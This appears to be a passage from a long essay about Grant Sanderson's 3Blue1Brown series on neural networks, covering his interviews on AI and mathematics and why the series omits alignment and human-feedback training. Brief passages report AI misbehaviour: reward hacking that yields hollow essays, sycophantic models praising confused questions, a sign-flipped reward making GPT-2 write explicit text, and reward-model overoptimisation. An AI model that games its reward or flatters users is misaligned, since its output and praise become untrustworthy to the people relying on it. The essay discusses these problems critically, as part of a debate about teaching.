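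There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. The researchers were testing their own tool, and two of the three teachers who helped choose the learning goals were co-authors. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage of the tool. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04, still below the usual limit of 0.05. They also excluded almost a third of the participants after assigning them to groups, which can make the groups less comparable.

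Nobody took the quiz before the lesson, and every group had a lesson. The experiment therefore shows that the videos taught less than the tool, but not how much the videos taught. The quiz also left out the mathematics, which Sanderson explains in most detail.

Several viewers in the experiment wanted quizzes or activities along the way, which a course can easily provide. Calvin's students calculated attention by hand, had part of a transformer program to work through, and took a quiz on the day they were due to have watched chapter 6. Their teacher also gave them Cho and colleagues' tool to explore alongside the video.

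None of the seven questions in the experiment was about how models are trained or what can go wrong with them. No study seems to have tested people before and after they watched the series, or measured whether watching it changed their views on AI risk.

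## What Sanderson has said about AI in interviews and talks

Sanderson has talked about AI on podcasts, once with the computer scientist Lex Fridman and twice with Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers. He discussed what he expects AI to be able to do and what that could mean for mathematicians and teachers.

| Date | Host | Time spent on AI | Questions about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
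| 2020 | Lex Fridman | About 15 minutes of more than two hours | None in that part |
| October 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel | The first 8 minutes of 91, and a few remarks later | None |
| June 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | Nearly all of 93 minutes | None, apart from a joke |

### 2020: "I think we'll get there"

Lex Fridman interviewed Sanderson on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Fridman asked what was most beautiful about neural networks, and Sanderson chose the layers. Each layer does the same arithmetic, but they end up doing very different things. He was thinking of Chris Olah's pictures of image networks, in which early layers respond to textures and later ones to eyes and then to whole animals. Sanderson had hoped to find a similar progression in his digit network in 2017, but did not find one.

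Fridman was surprised that a method as simple as gradient descent finds good solutions. Sanderson replied that, with 175 billion parameters, it is no great surprise that good solutions exist. He found it more interesting that training can reach them efficiently, which he attributed to the layered structure, because it makes the derivatives quick to compute. He compared this with Claude Shannon's proof that a randomly chosen code for protecting messages from noise would almost certainly be close to the best possible. Engineers still needed decades to find practical codes that good. A random code for 100-bit messages would need a table with $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$.

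Sanderson mentioned an email from someone who wanted GPT-3 to turn written descriptions into manim animations, and described this as "trying to put me out of a job here". He doubted that it would work as described. He thought it more promising to have a model produce many rough ideas and a person refine them.

GPT-3 was bad at continuing number sequences, and Sanderson used this to explain how mathematics differs from other kinds of understanding. Pattern recognition is most of understanding, he said, but a mathematician also has to test the pattern. His example came from one of the channel's earliest videos. Put points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line and count the regions inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so nearly everyone expects 32 next, but six points give at most 31. Each line adds one region and each crossing adds another, and any four points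 produce exactly one crossing, so the number of regions for $n$ points is

$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}$$

For six points that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. Nothing in the problem doubles, so an experienced mathematician would distrust a pattern of powers of two. Sanderson said he would be very impressed by an algorithm that tested its guesses this way, then added, "I think we'll get there", without saying when.

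Earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Sanderson said that to judge whether a trend will last, one should ask whether the thing grows in proportion to its own size and what might stop that, rather than simply extend the curve. He gave a puzzle about lily pads that double every day and cover a lake after 50 days. They cover half of it on day 49 and about 1 per cent on day 43. He was talking about epidemics and computer chips, and he didn't apply the method in the part of the interview on AI.

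He also advised people who popularise science to spend less time on theories of everything, which their audience won't be able to follow, and more on things that people can come to understand. He said the same about famous unsolved problems. He told Fridman that he deliberately left the latest progress around the Riemann hypothesis out of his videos because he preferred to explain something that fits into 20 minutes.

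### 2023: an Olympiad gold medal

Patel opened his October 2023 interview with Sanderson, *Grant Sanderson (@3blue1brown) — Past, present, & future of mathematics*, by asking whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Olympiad gives school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems, many of which seem to require real creativity.

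Sanderson answered that he had no idea what people mean by AGI. He said they seem to expect a sudden change, whereas he saw a gradual one. GPT-4 already seemed general to him in the sense that a single training method had made it useful for a very wide range of tasks. It was better than most people at mathematics, but not better than the best. A gold medal would impress him, but he said it would be "another one of those boxes", a historic moment like computers' victories at chess and Go rather than like the Industrial Revolution.

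Sanderson thought a model would need other abilities to replace workers, including handling more text at once, making connections over long periods, building relationships and understanding someone's point of view. Patel found it hard to believe that such creative problem-solving wouldn't also be useful in a lot of paid work. Sanderson didn't dispute the creativity, and compared it with that of image generators, which had impressed him about as much.

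He also guessed that an AI might get the medal by practising against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had done to master Go. It would produce large numbers of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He thought the proofs might be correct but leave readers wondering why anyone would have come up with them.

The first part of this came true within a year. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, reached the silver standard in 2024, and a later DeepMind model reached gold in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). The 2025 model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so Lean turned out to be unnecessary. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every leading model had won gold on the latest Olympiad. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University had predicted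 that no AI would win gold in 2026, because no company would bother to compete.

When he interviewed Sanderson again, Patel called the 2023 answer "very wise and correct", though he remembered the phrase as "another benchmark". The gold medal did come without an economic upheaval, but the forecast was cautious. Sanderson gave no date for the medal and didn't say how long the other obstacles would last. One of those obstacles has shrunk a great deal since, as some models now accept a million tokens at once. The forecast therefore shows that this medal was a poor sign of AI's effect on jobs, but it shows little about how large that effect will be.

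His own work supported his doubts at the time. Manim animations are written as text, so he thought he should have been the first YouTuber to benefit from a coding assistant, but the ones he tried didn't help much. They mixed up his version of manim with the community's and couldn't see what the code drew. More fundamentally, he often couldn't describe what he wanted except by writing the code.

Patel also asked where mathematicians could do the most good. Sanderson said that too many of them go into academia, finance and computing, and that he was considering an unusual video to make students think about the question. Students often tell him that they are going to graduate school in mathematics because of him, and part of him wonders, "do I want that?" He suggested that research grants might require mathematicians to spend a tenth of their time working with another department. He had no list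 of better careers, and neither he nor Patel suggested AI safety as one.

### 2026: three ways to prove the Riemann hypothesis

By the time of the second interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, published on 30 June 2026, Sanderson had spent over a year interviewing mathematicians about AI for a video series that was still a few months from completion. He had noticed their tone change between mid-2025 and 2026. He planned to begin the series with an Olympiad problem that the AI, many strong students and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had failed to solve. The problem suggests an elegant approach that cannot be proved optimal, because a much simpler one is better. Someone who treated it as an ordinary brain-teaser would probably have done well.

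Sanderson described AI's abilities as spiky, with mathematics as one spike and smaller spikes within it. In 2024 an AI system solved the Olympiad's geometry problem in 19 seconds but failed both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, and finished one point short of gold. He said it would have won gold if the contest had included a second geometry problem instead of a second combinatorics problem.

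Patel asked whether an AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Sanderson said it would depend on the solution. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single straight line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Sanderson could imagine three kinds of proof.

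An AI might find a connection between distant fields, which Sanderson calls a lightning bolt. In the 1970s the number theorist Hugh Montgomery was studying the gaps between the zeros and described his formula to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson recognised it from the study of random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Sanderson recalled the formula only roughly. For two zeros whose distance is $u$ times the average spacing, it is

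$$1 - \left(\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}\right)^2$$

This compares how often such pairs occur with how often they would occur if the zeros were scattered at random. At $u = 0.1$ the ratio is about 0.03, so the zeros rarely come close together. Montgomery and Dyson noticed the link between their fields because they happened to meet, but a language model has already been trained on text about both. Sanderson said that if a proof came from a link like this, it would require something quite different from what most office work requires.

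Another possibility was a new theory, which Sanderson called a new mountain. Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2, fits this description. Its proof connects two large theories that mathematicians had to build before anyone could ask how they were related. Sanderson would be surprised if an AI intelligent enough to build such theories didn't affect the rest of the economy.

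The AI might also just work harder and produce a thousand pages of reasoning with no new idea that people could learn from. In that case, he said, mathematicians would want someone to find the short version.

Less than five months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. A shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people can learn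 from. The line counts also can't show which of Sanderson's three descriptions fits best, because Lean code has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, whether or not the main idea is new.

Sanderson forecast that AI would find many more connections between fields over the next few years, but he hadn't predicted when an AI would prove the hypothesis. Some examples of such connections had already appeared. An OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Kontorovich, people used ideas from that disproof a week later to settle an unrelated problem.

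Sanderson found it strange that models hadn't made unexpected connections between fields sooner, and wondered whether the way they write was the reason. He asked Patel to imagine being locked in a box, receiving slips of paper, predicting the next word on each and losing his memory after every prediction. An essay produced this way might be nothing like the one Patel would otherwise have written. An unexpected link to another field is by nature an unlikely prediction. Patel thought the training data mattered more than the method of writing, since models can learn to step back and reconsider if their training rewards them for it.

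Sanderson suggested giving several copies of a model different starting points, with one trying to prove a statement while another tries to disprove it. People find it hard to forget an approach that isn't working, but a model can start again without its earlier reasoning. Trying both directions would have suited Erdős's conjecture, which, as Patel understood it, went so long without being disproved partly because most people were trying to prove it.

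### What is hard to reward

It is easy to recognise when a problem has been solved, so companies can train a model to solve more problems. Sanderson was less sure how anyone could train a model to ask good questions or invent good concepts. He addressed this through the history of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which he had spent a year studying for a video he never finished.

School students learn a formula for equations of degree two, and Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century found formulas for degrees three and four. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that symmetry explains why the method for degree four works. Take the expression $ab + cd$ and swap the letters in every possible way. There are 24 ways, but they give only three different results:

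$$ab+cd, \qquad ac+bd, \qquad ad+bc$$

This lets one reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. Doing the same for degree five would require an expression in five letters that takes only three or four different values under all 120 rearrangements, and there isn't one. Lagrange didn't solve the problem, so a system that rewarded only solutions would have given him nothing. Niels Henrik Abel later proved that no general formula for degree five exists. Évariste Galois then developed the idea of symmetry much further, but the French academy rejected his papers, and he died after a duel at 20. About a century passed between Lagrange's insight and the first modern treatment of groups. Physicists later used group theory to predict the existence of quarks.

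Human judges also failed to recognise a good idea for decades. Sanderson wondered whether a model could be rewarded for explaining a lot with a few small concepts, perhaps by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. This is close to the slogan behind his compression videos. He didn't think it would be easy. Brevity is also only a stand-in for understanding, since the shortest proof of a theorem may be one nobody can follow.

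He was more confident about correctness, because Lean can check it. He said one could have an AI keep extending Lean's library of mathematics, "look away for ten years" and then see what it had found. He thinks this is possible only in mathematics. Without such checks, a large volume of papers would be exhausting even if 99 out of 100 were right, because at ten papers a day, about 36 a year would be wrong and mathematicians wouldn't know which.

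Writing has no such check. Sanderson suspected that models can tell a mediocre essay from a good one, but not a good one from one that people would want to read. Patel thought they are also bad at imagining what a reader is thinking. Sanderson replied by describing an experiment in which people became worse at reading facial expressions after Botox had frozen their own faces, though he warned that he might have the details wrong. He argued that if people understand others partly by imitating them, it isn't surprising that a system with no face and a very different kind of brain has trouble.

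### Explaining, teaching and choosing a career

Sanderson used to think that AI would prove the theorems and mathematicians would take over his job of explaining them. By June 2026, he expected AI to be better than most people at explaining too, because people with the best new ideas, such as Einstein and Shannon, are often also very clear writers. He now thinks mathematicians may become more like museum curators, helping people decide which ideas are worth their time. He believes people will still want a human to do this, even if an AI chooses better, just as they will still want human musicians.

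For now, Sanderson often uses language models to find good writing by people. He once asked Claude for a video about a subject like semiconductors, and it recommended a good one but attributed it to 3Blue1Brown. He knew he had never made a video on that subject, and the video was someone else's.

Sanderson said teaching is among "the most stable post-AGI jobs" because so much of it is coaching and encouragement. This is consistent with what he argued to Patel in 2023, that friends, projects and a respected teacher matter more for learning than good explanations online. His evidence then was a handful of stories, including one about a professor who mistook a student for someone else, gave him a research problem and so changed the direction of his career. His forecast about teaching jobs also depends on AI making people richer and on parents wanting to spend the money on teachers.

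Sanderson advised students who want to become mathematicians to find out where their salary would come from and what they would do for other people in return. Universities pay some mathematicians for their prestige and others for teaching, and governments fund research because the public values basic science. He thought AI might change these reasons less than people expect. But he introduced this by saying he wouldn't trust his own advice, since he is a YouTuber and not a research mathematician.

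Sanderson expected modest practical benefits from faster mathematics. One mathematician had told him about a group whose simulations saved Boeing billions of dollars because it no longer had to take aircraft apart repeatedly for tests. Sanderson said he would be disappointed if AI's progress in mathematics produced nothing of economic value within five years. He also considered the awkward possibility that a great leap in pure mathematics would have no practical effect and would show how little of the subject is useful.

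### Jokes, fears and flattery

The only exchange about catastrophe lasted a few seconds. Patel asked what Sanderson would still be doing once AI could do nearly everything. He answered, "Something like what I am until I die." Patel joked that this might also be true if the "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, were right. Sanderson replied with the old joke that a man set on fire is warm for the rest of his life, and added, "So that's where I am with AI." Patel didn't follow up. The reply isn't evidence that Sanderson is worried or that he finds the worry silly.

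In the interview, Sanderson said "the biggest fear" was that an AI might produce a mathematical theory that looks right, and that people would spend years on it before finding the mistake. This may have already happened with a Japanese mathematician's attempted proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about adding whole numbers. The proof introduced a theory so unfamiliar that others needed years to make sense of it, and Sanderson thinks it is probably wrong. Safety researchers have a similar worry about AI systems whose work people can't check, but the harm in those cases could be much worse than wasted time. In mathematics, Lean can help by checking proofs automatically. Sanderson said people in every other field would love to have something like it.

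He and Patel also discussed two problems that alignment researchers study. Patel said reward hacking produces poor essays that have all the outward signs of good writing. Sanderson complained that a model will praise a confused question when a good teacher would tell the student to ask a different one. He called this sycophantic and "a little too placating". Both treated these problems as reasons models write and teach badly, and didn't ask what effects the same faults might have in a more capable system doing more important work.

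Mathematicians discussing AI among themselves can be just as focused on their own profession. Quanta recorded its panel in July 2026 at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, with Kontorovich, Akshay Venkatesh and Ravi Vakil. Sanderson was not on it. Steven Strogatz, one of the hosts, asked what mathematicians were worried about but not saying aloud. Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said he worried about young mathematicians, mainly because people hostile to universities were using AI as a pretext to cut funding for science, and less because AI would outdo them. He told the audience that the cuts had already begun.

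## Why the series explains mechanism and leaves out alignment

Sanderson doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the series has so little about alignment, and neither Fridman nor Patel asked him. He has talked about how he picks topics, why his plans change and who pays for the channel, so some explanations can start from his own words, but the others are guesses.

### Mathematics that people can see

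On the channel's website, Sanderson writes that he wants to make more people love mathematics, "whether for its utility or its beauty". He told The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, that he starts with the visuals and builds the explanation around them (*-e^iπ to Watch*). In a 2020 talk at Stanford, he played down usefulness, saying that nobody asks when they are going to use a work of fiction (The Stanford Daily, *3Blue1Brown creator Grant Sanderson ’15 talks engaging with math*, 2020).

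Sanderson mostly chooses topics with elegant mathematics he can draw. Even in language models he is drawn to the geometry, and UC Santa Cruz (2026) reported on a talk in which he connected high-dimensional spheres to such models. But a lack of such mathematics in alignment wouldn't fully explain why he leaves it out, because he counts neural networks among the channel's useful topics, separately from its beautiful puzzles. RLHF should be a good topic by that standard, since it turns a text predictor into an assistant.

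The second half is wrong. The true reward that falls while the reward model's score keeps rising is easy to draw, and a smaller puzzle comes before it. Suppose three people each rank three answers from a chatbot. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so to agree with all three majorities it would need

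$$r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$$

which is impossible. The best it can do is to give all three answers the same score. It then predicts that people will split evenly on every pair, when in fact they split two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, in his work on voting. It needs no calculus and takes a minute to draw, and it already shows that "what people prefer" may not be something a single score can express.

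A better version of this explanation is that Sanderson looks for mathematics that is finished but badly explained, though this doesn't account for chapter 7. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he told Patel how much he liked an article by the mathematician Timothy Chow on forcing, a technique for showing that the usual axioms can't settle certain questions. Chow calls forcing an unsolved expository problem, because the proofs exist but nobody has made them feel natural. Sanderson said this kind of work "is my whole life". Much of alignment doesn't fit, because researchers are still looking for the solutions. But chapter 7 is about how a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, which was also unsolved, and Sanderson made a lesson out of it with an invented example.

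The format of the lessons may explain the omission of alignment better than the subject's lack of elegant mathematics. Sanderson told The Aperiodical that his videos usually either present a puzzle or answer a question such as "What is a neural network?" Describing the parts and how they work answers that question completely. Alignment starts with the question of what the finished system will do, and a lesson called *But what is a GPT?* gives no particular reason to raise it. This explanation is an inference from his format, but it fits the content of the lessons better than the one based on elegance.

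Sanderson doesn't think everyone should choose problems by their beauty. When he recommends the payments company Stripe in *Opportunities for the 3b1b audience*, he praises its engineers for starting with important problems, even messy ones, instead of the prettiest ones.

### Old chapters and unfinished plans

The 2017 chapters leave out alignment because of when they were made. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published an early form of RLHF in June 2017, four months before chapter 1. But they had used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and few people outside the field had reason to notice.

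The age of the original series doesn't explain why the 2024 chapters leave out alignment. About five years after the first chapters, Sanderson told The Aperiodical that the deep learning series "could most certainly use some updating" because of everything that had happened since. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chapter 5 came out eleven months later, and the new chapters cover a newer architecture but not the dispute over AI risk.

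The best-supported explanation for the missing lesson on human feedback is that Sanderson planned to cover the subject but has been making other things. After the short introduction of November 2024, he published no neural network lesson of his own for more than eighteen months. Posts in Sanderson's *3Blue1Brown mailing list* show that in 2025 he worked on quantum computing in the spring, five guest videos in the summer, and Laplace transforms, a tool for solving differential equations, in the autumn. According to Reletter's *3Blue1Brown mailing list*, the next posts included one on a theorem about combing a hairy ball and one on a video about an M. C. Escher print, which was among his most involved.

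When Sanderson returned to language models, the planned lesson on cross-entropy grew into three. He writes in the newsletter that it is "not uncommon" for a topic to grow like this and that he loves this about the work. His habit of letting topics grow probably also explains why no lesson followed his promise in chapter 5 to say more about word positions, and why he shelved the video about Galois after a year of thinking about it.

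On 3Blue1Brown's jobs page, Sanderson writes that the topics he would love to cover are multiplying much faster than he can produce lessons. He still sees the channel as "a personal project, not as a production studio". Nearly every topic in mathematics also lacks a lesson, so the absence of one on alignment is weak evidence that he decided against it.

Still, he chose to use the three videos he had time to make about how language models learn on the idea he found hardest to resist, and he left feedback for later. Lack of time also can't fully explain the omission of alignment, because he doesn't have to make every video himself. Two of the five guest videos were about AI, one on how it generates video and the other on a system that solved Olympiad geometry problems. Outsiders can also pitch videos to him, and he pays them as co-authors if he takes one up, though he warns that he usually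 can't. A guest could have made a video on alignment, but it isn't known whether anyone offered.

### Disputed forecasts

A mathematics teacher can check a proof before showing it to millions of people, but nobody can check a claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and well-informed people give very different numbers. A careful teacher might avoid the whole subject for that reason.

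Sanderson has never given this as his reason, but some of his remarks suggest he would find it persuasive. When Patel asked whether faster progress in mathematics would be worth anything economically, Sanderson said he wasn't going to "put a flag in the sand", and he told students not to trust his career advice. But he made several forecasts in the same Dwarkesh Podcast conversation, including the one about teaching jobs. He is also spending more than a year on a video series about AI and mathematicians, a subject that is still unsettled. So he doesn't avoid forecasts in general, though he may think he has more right to an opinion on mathematics than on catastrophe.

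Caution is a reason to leave out predictions about superintelligence, but not to leave out what has already been observed. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a matter of record, and Gao and colleagues measured the decline in true reward in an experiment. On his website, Sanderson recommends that viewers take general questions to a language model, which he says is now "really quite good" on standard mathematics, and reminds them to check what it tells them. He could explain why a model might agree with a viewer's mistake without predicting anything about the future.

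### Other channels that cover risk

Other YouTube channels cover AI risk. Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, has explained alignment problems on his own channel since 2017. He also narrates for Rational Animations, which makes cartoons about AI and the long-term future. Both channels had well under a million subscribers in 2024, when 3Blue1Brown had over 6 million.

One of the cartoons, released by Rational Animations in January 2024, covers part of the lesson Sanderson hasn't made. It describes a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training GPT-2 on human feedback. The workers had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. It stayed fluent because the penalty for drifting from the original model still worked. In the formula for the best possible chatbot, the error changes $e^{r/\lambda}$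 to $e^{-r/\lambda}$. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, with $\lambda = 0.5$, this raises the probability of insulting the user from 0.25 to 0.78.

A video about AI risk can also reach as many people as one of Sanderson's. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, made by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, had over 10 million views by spring 2026, and another of the group's videos had over 3 million, according to its job advertisement *Open position* (2026). Chapter 5 had 11 million views that August, more than two years after its release. Whatever was true in 2024, it would be hard to argue now that only 3Blue1Brown can bring the subject to a large audience.

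But the totals don't show whether the same people watch both. The 80,000 Hours video describes a scenario in which AI companies lose control of their systems. A programmer who trusts Sanderson because he derives everything from dot products might never click on it, or might watch it and not see how it connects to the matrices in chapter 6. Dividing the work this way leaves a gap between a very clear account of the mechanism and a vivid account of the danger. Miles addresses that gap, but his audience is smaller. Sanderson has never said that he leaves out alignment because these channels exist, so this explanation is a guess.

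### Who pays

Sanderson advises students to find out where their salary would come from, and the same question applies to his own income. The policy on his website reads, "We do not do brand integrations or sponsorships in videos." Viewers support the channel through Patreon, a service for paying creators directly. In 3Blue1Brown's recommendation of the company, he says Patreon has long been vital to his career.

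Those viewers have some influence, because they see new videos early and Sanderson tries to answer their questions in the final version. Under chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun thank the Atlas Fellowship, among other supporters. The fellowship is a programme for gifted teenagers with roots in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. So at least some of the people paying for the lessons would presumably have welcomed one on alignment.

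3Blue1Brown also acknowledged "additional funding" for chapter 1 from Amplify Partners, the investment firm that Li worked for. The description of what appears to be chapter 2 credits viewers first ("Brought to you by you") and Amplify second, and adds that the firm would love to hear from founders of young machine learning companies. An investor looking for such founders benefits if people find neural networks exciting. But Li used her time in chapter 2 to discuss whether networks merely memorise, which would be an unusual way to promote them.

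Jane Street, a trading firm, has had the longest relationship with Sanderson. According to Jane Street's *We're sponsoring SoME3*, it sponsored one of his videos years ago and later his contest for mathematics explainers. The firm sponsors 3Blue1Brown, according to an advertisement on the Dwarkesh Podcast page for his June 2026 interview. He has also recorded a round-table discussion with its staff. Deep learning is now the largest driver of the firm's systematic trading, according to Jane Street's *Behind the scenes with 3Blue1Brown*, so it needs people who understand the kind of mathematics the series teaches.

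Early in 2026 Sanderson turned this kind of arrangement into a business. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* is a careers page where organisations recruit from his audience, and he compares it to a university's job fair. The page lists eight partners, none of which is an AI safety group. Besides Jane Street, they include MatX, which designs chips for language models, Luminal AI, whose software makes models run more efficiently, the search company Exa, and Doppel, which uses AI to defend against online threats. The others are the cryptography group 0xPARC, the nuclear energy company Oklo and BEAM, an education programme.

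No safety group is among the partners with pages elsewhere on the site, either. Those partners include Stripe, Patreon, the AI consultancy Kiso and a tutoring firm. The closest link to safety is a testimonial on the 3Blue1Brown page about Patreon, from an engineer whose machine learning systems encourage users to reconsider harmful posts. That is safety work, but it has little to do with alignment.

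The list supports only limited conclusions. Organisations ask to join, and 3Blue1Brown says it cares mainly about whether their technical staff love working there. Perhaps no safety group has asked, or the price was too high. The leading AI companies, which would have the most to lose from a critical lesson, aren't on the list, and a company that sells chips has no obvious reason to object to an explanation of reward models.

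The dates don't support a simple explanation based on influence either. The first seven chapters and the short introduction came out before the careers page opened, and only the compression videos came out after. A draft of the page, 3Blue1Brown's *add recruitment page and sub-pages*, apparently existed by May 2024, so Sanderson was already thinking about recruiting when he made chapter 7. But in that chapter he announced a lesson on human feedback and linked to alignment research, which he is unlikely to have done to please future partners.

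There is no direct evidence that money shaped the content, such as a partner's request, a dropped script or a statement from someone involved. The list shows which careers he recommends to people who like the series, but that matters more for whether the omission is a fault than for why it happened. His arrangements may change again, as the summary of an interview on The Luba Show lists "rethinking sponsorships" among its topics.

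### Whether the omission is a fault

Nobody seems to have published an argument for or against leaving alignment out of the series. The main arguments on both sides are fairly easy to make, partly from what Sanderson has said about teaching.

The argument that leaving out alignment is a fault starts with his influence. He told Patel that much of his work is deciding what is worth saying, and that people who trust him are "curious what I would choose to put forward". He advises university students to choose courses less by subject and more by who teaches them. If viewers follow that advice, what they learn about AI depends heavily on what he finds interesting, and after eleven lessons they might reasonably assume they have seen the important parts.

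A passing remark in a video can change somebody's career. On the 3Blue1Brown page about Patreon, Sanderson recalls that Patreon's vice-president of product told him he had joined the company after hearing it mentioned in a video. By Stephen McAleese's estimate, only about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. If one in every 20,000 views of chapter 5 had led somebody into the field, it would have gained another 550 people. The real number would depend on how many jobs there were, but very few people other than Sanderson could affect a field of that size by mentioning it.

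The best reply is that the same argument applies to every good cause. People worried about pandemics or nuclear war could also use a few hundred more mathematicians, and a teacher who covered every such cause would have little time left for his lessons. His influence also comes from explaining things he has worked hard to understand. If he repeated an argument about AI risk that he only half understood, his viewers would trust it as much as they trust his linear algebra, so a bad explanation might do more harm than none.

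That reply is a strong argument against asking him to campaign, but a weaker one against asking for a few sentences, since AI is the subject of the series and not just one cause among many. Chapter 7 already links to alignment research. He could have explained why people do that research in half a minute, without having to agree with them.

People who defend the series can say that an accurate account of the mechanism is valuable whatever the viewer concludes about risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who thinks the idea absurd can both learn from chapter 6 and then argue from a shared understanding of the model. Teachers use the lessons for very different purposes, from MIT AI Alignment's programme about risk to the German course on data analysis, and some might have stopped assigning them if Sanderson had argued for either side. People also don't expect a course on engines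 to cover traffic deaths, and judging AI risk takes knowledge of politics, economics and security that a mathematician may not have.

But a course on engines does cover how to control one. Early steam engines had a governor, a pair of spinning weights that partly closed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast. Some governors instead made the speed swing further and further in both directions. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out why. He wrote an equation for small disturbances and showed that they die away only if every solution of a certain polynomial has a negative real part. Keeping an engine at a safe speed had become a mathematical problem, and engineers still study such systems with Laplace transforms, the topic of Sanderson's lessons in autumn 2025.

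Human feedback is much more like the governor than like traffic deaths. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a model that has had this later training, and few of them will ever see what it would have written without it. An explanation of the chatbot that stops after pre-training therefore leaves out part of the mechanism, even setting danger aside. Sanderson seems to agree, because he listed human feedback among the topics for the next chapter.

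The complaint about the missing lesson is much stronger than the complaint that he failed to warn people, because it doesn't depend on any view about AI risk. A fair answer is that he works slowly and may still make the lesson. The complaint about warning people also depends on the claim that a warning from him would have led them to do something useful. The story about Patreon makes that believable, but it is one story, and the man in it only had to apply for a job.
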